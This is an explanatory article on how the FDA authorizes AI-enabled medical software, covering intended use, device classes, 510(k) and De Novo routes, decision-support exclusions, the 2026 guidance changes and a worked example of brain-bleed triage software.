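# FDA authorization of AI medical software and its effect on how startups build products

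## How the FDA regulates medical devices that use AI

A company normally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, before it can sell a medical device in the United States. The FDA decides whether to grant authorization after reviewing what the company submits. Software can be a medical device, just as a catheter or a heart valve can. For example, a program that looks for signs of a stroke on a brain scan is legally a device, and so is the scanner. An AI-enabled device is a medical device, either software alone or software inside a machine, in which an AI model performs a medical function. Startups make some of these products, and the FDA's requirements affect their early decisions about which data to collect, what to build first and how long their money has to last.

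The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Hospitals also use AI for billing and paperwork, and the FDA has no authority over software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

### Intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, medical devices include instruments, machines and similar articles intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease (Sarata, 2023, *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*). Unlike a drug, a device does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in the body. Congress has since excluded several kinds of software function from the definition, including administrative tools and some clinical decision support (software that informs a clinician's decision).

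Under the binding definition, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses*, a device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labeling. Evidence of that intent includes advertisements, salespeople's spoken claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, so a company cannot settle the intended use simply by declaring it. If a company labels its software "for research" while its sales staff tell hospitals that it finds cancer, the software is legally a product for finding cancer. But a company's knowledge that doctors use its authorized device for another purpose is not enough by itself to give the device a new intended use.

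The FDA authorizes a product for a particular use, not an AI model as such. If one neural network runs in a program that sorts a radiologist's worklist and in another that judges whether a lump is malignant, those programs are two devices, and a mistake by the second could cause a different kind of harm. If a university uses the same network to count cells in archived slides for a journal article, the software may not be a device.

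The FDA has kept to this principle with foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies can build many specific products on. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a scheme under which details of such a model could go into a file at the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that submitting the file would not authorize the model for any device use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

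### Risk classes and controls

According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the agency has sorted medical devices into about 1,700 generic types across 16 medical specialties and assigned each type to one of three classes. The class depends on the device's intended use and its risk to the patient or user, and it determines the requirements, or "controls", that the device must meet.

| Class | Risk | Requirements | Usual route to market | Examples |
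|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | General controls | None for about three-quarters of Class I devices, which are exempt from premarket notification | Elastic bandages, tongue depressors |
| II | Moderate | General and special controls | 510(k), or De Novo for the first device of a new type | Dialysis equipment, many catheters |
| III | High | General controls and premarket approval | Premarket approval (PMA) | Mechanical heart valves, implantable infusion pumps |

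General controls apply to all medical devices. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* page, they require a manufacturer to register with the agency, list its devices, follow good manufacturing practice and report adverse events, and they allow the FDA to order a recall or ban a device. The FDA writes special controls for specific types of Class II device, and these can include particular tests or labeling, a patient registry, or surveillance after sale. Most AI-enabled devices have been Class II.

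A new type of device automatically starts in Class III, the top of this scale, however harmless it is. This applies to any device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976, when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments. The FDA writes in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) that this happens "by operation of law". The device stays in Class III until the agency acts, and two of the three routes to market are in effect ways out of that class.

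### Cleared, granted, approved

The most common route to market is the 510(k), a submission named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. At least 90 days before marketing a device, the company must file a 510(k) showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use, and their technology must either be the same or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees that they are equivalent, the new device is placed in the same class as its predicate.

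If a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, its maker can submit a De Novo request. The FDA then decides whether general controls, alone or with special controls, are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective. If they are, it puts the device in Class I or II, and later devices of that type can use the 510(k) route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide valid scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, not just that it is equivalent to an older device.

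The FDA *clears* a 510(k), *grants* a De Novo request and *approves* a premarket approval application (PMA), and "authorization" covers all three. Journalists and doctors often say "approved" for everything. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) does so in its title, although by its own totals only 21 of those entries came through a PMA. A company has to be more careful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, any claim that "creates an impression of official approval" because of a 510(k) is misleading and counts as misbranding, which violates the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so a startup with a clearance should say "FDA-cleared" on its website.

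### Law and guidance

Only part of what the FDA publishes about AI devices is binding. Companies must follow acts of Congress and the regulations that the agency issues under them, including the special controls for each device type. Guidance documents bind neither the public nor the FDA, under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The FDA's *Guidances* page describes them as the agency's "current thinking", to be read as recommendations unless they cite a specific legal requirement, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Doing so is harder for a startup than following the guidance, which tells it roughly what reviewers expect, because it has to persuade them that its own method is good enough.

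Law and FDA guidance can cover the same subject. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), authorized with a device, lists changes the company can later make without a new submission. PCCPs have legal effect because Congress wrote them into law in 2022, but the FDA's August 2025 final guidance on what an AI company should put in one is nonbinding. By contrast, the statute requires the maker of a device that can connect to the internet to include in its submission a plan for handling cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

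The August 2026 paper with the foundation-model scheme carries even less weight than guidance. As Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*, it is neither draft nor final guidance. It lists 26 questions for comment, and a startup that planned around it would be relying on rules that do not exist yet.

### A worked example: software that flags brain bleeds

Suppose a startup has trained a model to detect bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. Such bleeds can kill quickly, and in a busy hospital a scan may wait in a queue before a radiologist opens it. The startup's software examines each scan as it arrives and, when it detects a possible bleed, alerts the radiologist on duty, who can then read that scan sooner.

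The startup must first work out whether its software is a device. It is, because it analyzes a patient's CT scan to speed up a diagnosis, and none of the exclusions covers software that does this. A program that only booked the scanner's appointments would be administrative support, which is outside the FDA's authority.

The startup can then find its product's class by searching the FDA's *Product Classification* database, which lists "radiological computer-assisted triage and notification software" as a Class II device type. The FDA labels this type with the three-letter product code QAS. It created the type in February 2018, when it granted Viz.ai's De Novo request for ContaCT, which alerts stroke teams to a suspected blockage in a large blood vessel of the brain. Before that decision, a brain-bleed product identical to the startup's, with no other predicate, would have started in Class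 III.

The startup has to check that its product fits the type. Software of this type notifies clinicians that a scan needs attention, but it does not mark any part of the image or remove cases from the reading queue. The hospital still follows its usual process for every patient. If the startup's engineers add an outline around the suspected bleed, as customers may well ask them to, the product no longer fits this type and may fall under the FDA's separate regulations for software that analyzes images or detects and diagnoses disease.

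Triage software must also meet special controls, which are legally binding. The FDA wrote them to address specific risks to patients, such as a missed bleed waiting longer for treatment or a false alarm pushing another patient's scan down the queue. The startup must describe its algorithm in detail, specify its tests in advance and show that the software provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time before someone reviews an urgent scan. Its test data must include enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different equipment, to estimate performance in each. The labeling must state the intended patients, the compatible scanners and the situations in which the software may fail.

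The startup then needs a predicate, and at least one device is a close match. In a letter dated April 13, 2020, the FDA (2020) cleared CuraCloud's CuraRad-ICH, which also flags suspected brain bleeds, as a Class II device with product code QAS. The startup's route is therefore a 510(k).

A startup might hope to skip premarket notification, since the FDA can exempt Class II device types from it. Harrison.ai had petitioned for such an exemption, with conditions, for four types of radiology AI, including triage software. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency refused on April 1, 2026. Authorization attaches to a product, and the FDA argued that one clearance does not show that a company will develop its next device well. The agency cited one product code for computer-aided detection and diagnosis. Over several years it had put every submission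 under that code on hold, each time partly because of the performance testing or its results, and in many cases the manufacturer already had an authorized product of this general kind. The refusal means that a startup cannot rely on an earlier clearance to bring out a second triage product without review.

### The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analyzed all 1,614 entries, which had decision dates from September 1995 to June 2026.

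The 510(k), the route open to the brain-bleed startup, accounts for 1,553 entries (96.2%), against 40 De Novo grants (2.5%) and 21 premarket approvals (1.3%). Sarata cites FDA figures showing that 82% of all medical devices cleared or approved in 2017 went through the 510(k), so AI devices appear to rely on it more than other devices do, though the two figures cover different years. Alshahrani cautions that heavy use of the 510(k) is not in itself a sign of weak oversight, because it is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of every kind. It does mean that most AI devices reached the market by comparison with an earlier product.

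Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries (76.2%), cardiovascular devices for 154 (9.5%) and neurology for 73 (4.5%). Radiology's share has fallen from a peak of 85.7% in 2020–2022 to 76.8% since the start of 2023, though the number of radiology entries added each year has kept rising. Other specialties have grown faster, with products including software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy and home tests for sleep apnea.

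Annual authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and Alshahrani estimates average growth of 35.3% a year over that period. The FDA authorized 181 devices in the first half of 2026, up from 176 in the same months of 2025, which would be a sharp slowdown in growth if it held. But the FDA adds some devices to the list late, after it has published their decision summaries, so the 2026 count will probably rise.

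The entries belong to 559 manufacturer groups, counting a parent company and its subsidiaries as one. More than half of the groups (325) have a single entry, and 277 first appeared in 2023 or later, so newcomers are getting authorized. The list does not include company size, so the number of startups among them is unknown. Large companies are strongest in equipment. About a quarter of the entries (399) fall under codes for imaging systems such as ultrasound, CT and MR machines, and seven big manufacturers hold 72% of those.

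These totals count authorizations, not distinct products, so a company that obtains a new clearance for an updated version gets a new entry. Aidoc, which makes triage software for radiology, has 35 entries under six product names. When Alshahrani merged repeat entries by maker and device name, the total fell from 1,614 entries to about 1,195 devices, and the shares by specialty and route barely changed.

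The list is also incomplete. The FDA finds entries mainly by searching its public decision summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, according to its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, so a device whose summary never mentions AI can be missing. The agency updates the list at intervals, and in June 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still giving a total of about 1,450. The list has no information on clinical performance, recalls or whether any hospital has bought a device. It covers only successful submissions, so it doesn't show how many companies tried for authorization and gave up.

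## When medical software counts as a device

Many AI products that doctors and patients use will never appear on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. The law does not treat some of them as devices, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some others. A startup can often decide which group its product falls into, because that depends on what data the software uses, who reads its output, how urgent the decision is and what the company promises customers.

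### How the FDA works out intended use

Intended use depends on a product's design and marketing as well as its label, so renaming a product does not change its intended use. If the brain-bleed startup called its software a "workflow assistant" and took the word "bleed" off its website, the software would still pick out scans with suspected bleeds and alert the radiologist on duty. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, intended use can also change after sales begin. A reseller that promotes the software for a purpose the startup did not intend must supply labeling for the new use.

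In 2025 the FDA applied this definition to WHOOP, which makes a screenless fitness band. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. Congress has excluded software from the device definition if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and WHOOP told the agency that the feature was for wellness. The FDA rejected the argument in a warning letter of July 14, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). It cited the company's claims, including a promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the feature's design, which showed each reading on a gauge colored green, yellow and orange.

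The FDA also argued more broadly that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. If that is right, a company cannot make such an estimate a wellness feature by describing it differently. The agency noted that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels never mentioned hypertension. It gave WHOOP's disclaimers little weight, partly because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

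The letter came barely two months after WHOOP's first meeting with the agency, according to Mintz's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry that Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025). *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive. It noted that less than a month before the letter, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, WHOOP's among them. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP said in August it would not disable the feature.

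### The four criteria for decision support

The wellness exclusion that WHOOP relied on is one of five that Congress added in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The others cover administrative software, electronic patient records, software that stores or displays test results, and some clinical decision support. The exclusions apply to software functions rather than whole products, so one product can contain both a device function and a non-device function. The FDA may regulate only the device function, though it may consider how the non-device function affects the device function. The agency can also regulate an excluded records, data-display or decision-support function if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. Before doing so, it must publish a proposed order and take comments for at least 30 days.

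Decision support software must meet four criteria to be excluded from the definition of a device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them.

The inputs criterion rules out software that acquires, processes or analyzes a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system. Even an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyzes it for a medical purpose. A pattern means repeated measurements, so one glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between the two. It treats five consecutive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, but it has no objection to software that uses a lung patient's average daily step count.

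The information criterion covers software that works on medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses, test results, a radiologist's written report or a clinical guideline. The information's relevance must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources". If a startup discovers a new link between a genetic variant and heart disease, software that uses the variant meets the device definition while the link is still the startup's own finding.

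Under the recommendation criterion, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, a term that includes nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. Software can meet the criterion by listing treatment options, ranked or not, but it fails if it gives a specific diagnosis or a directive to treat, because the FDA regards that as replacing or directing the professional's judgment. Software that advises patients or their caregivers also fails the criterion.

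The independent-review criterion is probably the hardest for a company that sells a neural network to meet. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that the company explain in plain language what data the software uses, how the company developed the algorithm and how well it performed in validation, even if the software is proprietary. One of the agency's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program is a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the makeup of the development and validation data, or the variables that drove each recommendation.

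Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion no matter how much the company discloses. The FDA's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which gets worse when they have no time to consider anything else.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's first final guidance on clinical decision support, issued in 2022, was much stricter than its 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022). McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 guidance "set a dismal record for pushback". The FDA replaced it on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on January 29.

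The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated such software as a device, while software that offered a list of options could avoid that classification, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The agency still holds that a single specific output fails the recommendation criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device requirements. The software is still legally a device, according to the National Law Review.

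The FDA also stopped objecting to time-critical software under the recommendation criterion and now objects only under independent review. This makes little practical difference, because software for urgent decisions still fails the independent review criterion and cannot benefit from the enforcement discretion. The FDA also clarified that vital signs taken by staff at separate visits generally do not form a pattern, which helps developers who use routine records.

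The criteria did not change, since only Congress can change them. Software that analyzes scans or gives patients medical recommendations is still a device. FDA staff reviewed the revisions at a public town hall in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), and said they had added only one new example of software outside the definition.

The FDA revised its wellness guidance on the same day, and this revision departed more sharply from the agency's earlier position. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA does not intend to examine a low-risk product meant solely for general wellness. The product must not pierce the skin, sit inside the body, or use a technology, such as a laser, that needs special safeguards. The new version adds that a non-invasive sensor can qualify even if it reports blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised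 Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that this departs from the position the FDA took in mid-2025.

Several conditions apply. The maker cannot present the product as a substitute for an authorized device, use it to guide treatment, or claim that it is "medical grade". The maker must validate any number that looks like a clinical measurement, but its own testing is enough. The FDA said in a separate town hall on wellness products that it had no specific validation requirements, though it may ask for a summary.

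The agency was stricter about notifications. An app may tell a user "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days" and suggest seeing a doctor. It may send this message at 100 beats per minute, the clinical threshold for tachycardia, but it may not display that threshold or name the condition. It also may not use colors or sounds that mark a reading as abnormal, as the gauge in WHOOP's original feature arguably did.

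WHOOP changed the feature and its labeling, and on June 17, 2026 the FDA closed the case. The agency wrote in its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified", and that this decision did not cover later modifications or WHOOP's other products.

### Hard cases

One program estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test, and shows the score to a doctor. The inputs are ordinary medical information, and the doctor has time to check them. The program fails the recommendation criterion because it gives only a single score, but the FDA lists this program among those it will not regulate. If the program instead predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it, because the doctor must act too quickly to review the basis of the prediction.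 Staff said at the FDA town hall that some predictions of harm within a day could still go unregulated, so 24 hours is not a fixed cutoff.

**Software that reads a CT scan.** The brain-bleed product fails the inputs criterion, and the startup can't fix that through labeling. Software that read the radiologist's written report instead of the scan would meet the criterion, but an alert about a bleed would still concern an urgent decision. The FDA's examples of devices include software that uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major center. The report-reading version would also lose most of its value, because its alert would come only after a radiologist had read the scan.

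Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and software can look for it in laboratory results and other hospital records. The FDA names a sepsis alarm as an example of a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. Other alerting software can fall outside the definition of a device, such as a warning that two drugs interact, and so can a risk score for intensive-care patients if it leaves staff time to review its basis. A company that sells a sepsis alert would struggle to claim that its users have such time, because hospitals buy the alert for its speed.

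Many clinics use AI software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. If the software only records what the doctor and patient said, it probably has no medical purpose of its own and so doesn't meet the basic definition of a device. Congress also excluded electronic patient records from the definition if a professional creates or reviews the record, the software is part of certified health information technology, and it does not interpret the record for diagnosis or treatment.

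The FDA's decision-support guidance has no example of a note-taking tool, so a startup whose note-taking tool also suggests a diagnosis has to reason from similar cases. The closest is software that summarizes a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis from clinical guidelines, which the FDA will leave alone if a professional reviews and finalizes the result. If the tool instead analyzed the patient's voice for signs of depression, it would likely be a device. FDA staff said the same at the town hall about software that recommends mental health care from a short voice recording.

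**A general chatbot asked about chest pain** is the least settled case. A company that sells a chatbot for writing and research, and makes no health claims, can argue that it never intended the chatbot to diagnose anything. But it presumably knows that people ask about symptoms, and under the Code of Federal Regulations, that knowledge can be evidence of intent. The rule that knowledge alone is not enough applies only to devices that the FDA has already authorized or exempted from premarket notification. The company's argument is weaker still if it launches a health mode or advertises the chatbot as a way to find out whether chest pain is serious. The decision-support exclusion would not apply, because the user is a patient.

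FDA staff said at the town hall that a large language model used by doctors can in principle meet the independent-review criterion by showing them the basis for its answers. That argument is hard to make for software that assesses chest pain, because the agency's examples of devices include software that uses electrocardiogram reports and blood tests to identify possible heart attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the products whose regulatory status has become less clear, and says the 2026 wellness guidance only partly resolves the question.

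### Designing a product to stay outside

Companies have reason to avoid device status because a product that can go straight to market is cheaper and launches sooner, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026). The FDA does not expect the maker of a low-risk wellness product to register, file a 510(k), run a device quality system, report adverse events or meet the agency's cybersecurity requirements. A startup with limited funding can therefore have paying customers while a competitor is still collecting data for its submission.

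To stay outside device regulation, a startup gives up much of what would make its product medically valuable. A wellness company cannot say that its band detects hypertension, even if the band does so accurately. A decision-support company has to leave out scans and urgent cases, cannot give its recommendations to patients, and must disclose enough of its method for a doctor to check the result. None of these companies can advertise FDA clearance, which some hospitals may want before they buy.

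The brain-bleed startup could, for example, begin with software that reads finished radiology reports and lists follow-up options. The FDA gives a similar program, for patients with low bone density, as an example of software that is not a device. The startup could sell its program without a submission, but the program would not use its main asset, the model for reading CT scans.

A startup whose software is outside FDA regulation also has to check whether each new feature would change that. The two guidance documents give examples of products that the FDA leaves unregulated, along with small changes that would bring each one under regulation.

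| Product the FDA leaves alone | Change that brings it under regulation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan for cognitive impairment, based on diagnosis, age and other conditions | The software also analyzes PET scans | It now uses a medical image |
| Recommended care for chronic low back pain | It also covers acute back pain after an injury | The decision may be urgent |
| Estimate of the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | It predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | The decision is urgent |
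| Wristband that reports sleep, pulse and validated blood pressure | The company's claims imply a medical use | The product is no longer solely for wellness |

An engineer who adds a PET scan as an input to improve accuracy, or a salesperson who tells a cardiologist that a wristband is "good enough for your patients", could unknowingly make the company the seller of an unauthorized device. If a product has several functions, adding one that counts as a device does not make the others devices, but the startup still needs authorization before it sells the new function.

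A product excluded by law is harder for the FDA to start regulating than one covered by enforcement discretion. To regulate a decision-support function that meets all four criteria as a device, the FDA must normally issue a formal order under the procedure Congress prescribed. But it can change its enforcement policy on single-answer software, and on wellness products that are legally devices, by issuing new guidance, as it did in January 2026. A company unsure of its position can ask the FDA, for instance through a Pre-Submission, a formal request for feedback before it files anything.

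### The dispute over the 2026 reading

Supporters of the looser reading have a good argument from the text of the law. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Congress wrote that the software must support or provide recommendations, without mentioning a list of options or urgent decisions. The old rule also perversely let a company avoid regulation by adding worse drugs to the screen when guidelines pointed to only one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges similar restraint on generative AI and asks the agency not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition.

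The main worry about single recommendations is automation bias, because a doctor who sees only one option has no alternative on the screen to prompt a second thought. The FDA requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for the recommendation, but it does not check this before the product goes on sale. The company also decides whether only one option is "clinically appropriate," a term the FDA's guidance does not define. One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Doctors may well disagree about whether only one drug is appropriate in such a case.

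Lawyers disagree about how much FDA policy has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the decision-support revisions incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) described a significant shift across the wellness and decision-support policies together. Cooley's description fits decision support, where the FDA still regulates the riskiest software, and Sheppard Mullin's fits blood pressure wearables better.

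The strongest case against the new wearables policy comes from the FDA's own warning letter to WHOOP, in which the agency argued that estimating blood pressure is not low-risk. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves and go untreated until a stroke or heart attack. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA relies on validation and on limits to what the company claims, but a person with hypertension can still buy the band and trust it, as the agency said some WHOOP users were doing. On the other hand, hypertension often has no symptoms, and a band may prompt someone to see a doctor when they otherwise wouldn't have.

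Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has questioned whether software should have to be either a commercial device or unregulated. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he wants Congress to write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. Those rules would not cover a startup's wristband. The FDA will struggle to learn from experience whether its new wearables policy is safe, because it no longer expects makers of qualifying products to report injuries or deaths.

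## 510(k) clearance and substantial equivalence

To get 510(k) clearance, a startup making brain-bleed software has to show that the software is as safe and effective as a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The FDA relies partly on its earlier decisions about that predicate.

### The steps of the decision

The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a nonbinding guidance document, sets out the decision as a series of questions that reviewers take in order.

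Reviewers first check that the company has named a legal predicate. This can be a device that was on the market before May 28, 1976 and does not need premarket approval, one that the FDA has moved out of Class III, or one that the agency has already found substantially equivalent to another device. A device cannot be a predicate if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. CuraRad-ICH, the startup's likely predicate, qualifies because the FDA cleared it through a 510(k).

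The two devices must then have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. Their indications for use, which name the disease and the patients, can differ. In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants to sell a metal plate for fractures in both the shaft and the ends of a long bone. One earlier plate is for shafts and another is for ends, but all three have the same intended use, which is to fix long-bone fractures. However, a new indication creates a new intended use if it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not raise, or makes an existing one much more serious. For example, a surgical tool cleared for destroying heart tissue has a new intended use if its maker says it treats atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That treatment requires the surgeon to burn a far more extensive pattern into the heart, and the FDA wants a study of how patients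 fare.

For this comparison, the FDA looks at the labeling proposed in the company's submission. Once a product is on the market, wider evidence, such as sales claims, can also establish its intended use. The startup's proposed label says the software alerts radiologists to suspected bleeds on head CT scans, so it matches the predicate. The startup would have a harder time if it wanted to include newborns and the predicate covered only adults, or if it wanted to screen people with no symptoms. The FDA lists changes in patient population and changes from diagnosis to screening among those most likely to affect safety or effectiveness.

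Reviewers next compare the technology. The law treats two devices as technologically different if there is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features. A difference is acceptable unless it raises a "different question" of safety or effectiveness, one that did not apply to the predicate and poses a significant concern. Replacing a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser fails this test because it raises the new question of whether the laser's heat could harm the embryo.

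The startup's neural network differs from CuraCloud's, at least in the scans used to train it. But reviewers would ask the same questions about both: how many bleeds the software misses, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether it works on scanners from different manufacturers. The startup should therefore pass, but it might not if its software, unlike the predicate, kept learning from each hospital's scans after installation. Reviewers would then have to ask whether the accuracy they had checked would last. The FDA writes that it rarely rejects a device at this step.

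In the last step, reviewers examine the performance data, asking first whether the company's test methods are acceptable and then whether the results show equivalence. Congress has told the FDA to request only the minimum information it needs to decide, but that amount grows with the differences between the devices.

The triage regulation also applies whichever predicate the startup picks. Besides the requirements on algorithms, test data and labeling that the startup already knows about, FindLaw's copy of the regulation lists standalone testing, which measures the software's accuracy with no clinician involved. It also lists software documents such as a hazard analysis and a record linking requirements to tests. The label must report accuracy with confidence intervals and break the results down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

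If the FDA finds that a device has no valid predicate, has a new intended use, or uses technology that raises different questions, the device goes into Class III and needs a De Novo grant or premarket approval. If the data are merely too weak, the company can file another 510(k) with better data. The FDA normally asks for the missing information before it refuses, and puts the submission on hold while it waits. According to the 2014 guidance, only about 10% of refusals are due to a new intended use.

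### How a predicate limits what a startup can claim

According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate determines the product's classification, its special controls and the evidence needed to show equivalence. The predicate therefore also limits what a startup's sales staff can say. With a triage predicate, they can say that the software tells radiologists which scan to open first, but not that it catches bleeds radiologists miss, because that is a detection claim.

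A startup can't take its intended use from one device and compare its technology with a second device that has a different intended use. The FDA calls this a "split predicate" and rejects it. For example, a startup whose software outlines brain bleeds on the image cannot cite CuraRad-ICH for the intended use and a lung-nodule detector for the outlining. It can cite several predicates if they all share its intended use, or if its product has separate functions that each have their own predicate. In the second case, it must show that every function is equivalent.

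A company may also cite a "reference device" to support its scientific methods. In the FDA's example, the maker of a knee implant with a new coating uses the coating tests from a hip implant. The hip implant isn't a predicate, and the maker can't use it to show that the intended use is the same.

Four classifications cover most of the choices open to a startup whose AI looks for disease on scans.

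| Classification | Product codes | What the software does | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification (21 CFR 892.2080) | QAS, QFM | Tells clinicians that a scan needs prompt review, without marking the image | Effective triage, such as a shorter wait before review |
| Medical image analyzer (892.2070) | MYN | Points the reader to suspicious places on the image | Better performance by readers who use it |
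| Diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer (892.2060) | POK | Characterizes an abnormal area that has already been found | Better performance by readers who use it |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | QBS, QDQ | Finds abnormalities and helps characterize them | Better detection or diagnosis by readers who use it |

The evidence differs because each type of software affects the radiologist differently. Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans, but they still read each one as usual. Detection software can change the reading itself, since a radiologist may look less carefully at unmarked areas. Diagnostic software can influence whether a patient has a biopsy. *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, a regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires test results showing that the device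 improves readers' performance in its intended population.

A company could turn the same brain-bleed model into a triage product or a detection product, but the detection product would need a more demanding study. The cancer classification would not apply to a bleed. A detection product also can't readily substitute for a diagnostic one. Carey reported that, in the FDA's view, a company needs different methods to test software that finds something suspicious and software that scores a finding the user has already selected.

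In 2026 the FDA issued *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software*, which created a separate Class II device type for software that takes measurements from images and comes with a predetermined change control plan.

### The objection to chains of predicates

A cleared device can be the predicate for the next one, so clearances form chains. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) argues that this is the wrong way to assess machine learning. Kim starts from the fact that the 510(k) compares a device with a predecessor, which is correct under the law, but goes too far in describing the route as designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing. The statute lets the FDA demand clinical or scientific data when a device's technology differs from its predicate's, and the triage regulation requires test results for every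 product.

A new device can differ from its predicate in its algorithm or its purpose. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third of the devices originated from devices without AI. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that the devices authorized in 2024 had 141 different primary predicates, of which 50 (35.5%) did not use AI. The true share may be lower, because they counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which is incomplete.

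Some AI devices also differ from their predicates in purpose. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) examines AI devices for intensive care, including 24 that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) pathway. Most differed from their predicates in small ways, such as a changed algorithm or a narrower group of patients. Three had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body and kinds of image. One of the three devices was a version of Aidoc's BriefCase that flags badly placed breathing tubes on chest X-rays.

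AI software can be cleared as substantially equivalent to a device that detects a different condition because the FDA defines intended use broadly. The triage regulation describes software that alerts clinicians to time-sensitive images, and it names no disease or organ, so tools that flag a blocked artery in the brain, a bleed, or a misplaced tube can all share one intended use. Over a chain of clearances, modest differences between each device and the one before it may add up until the last device has little in common with the first.

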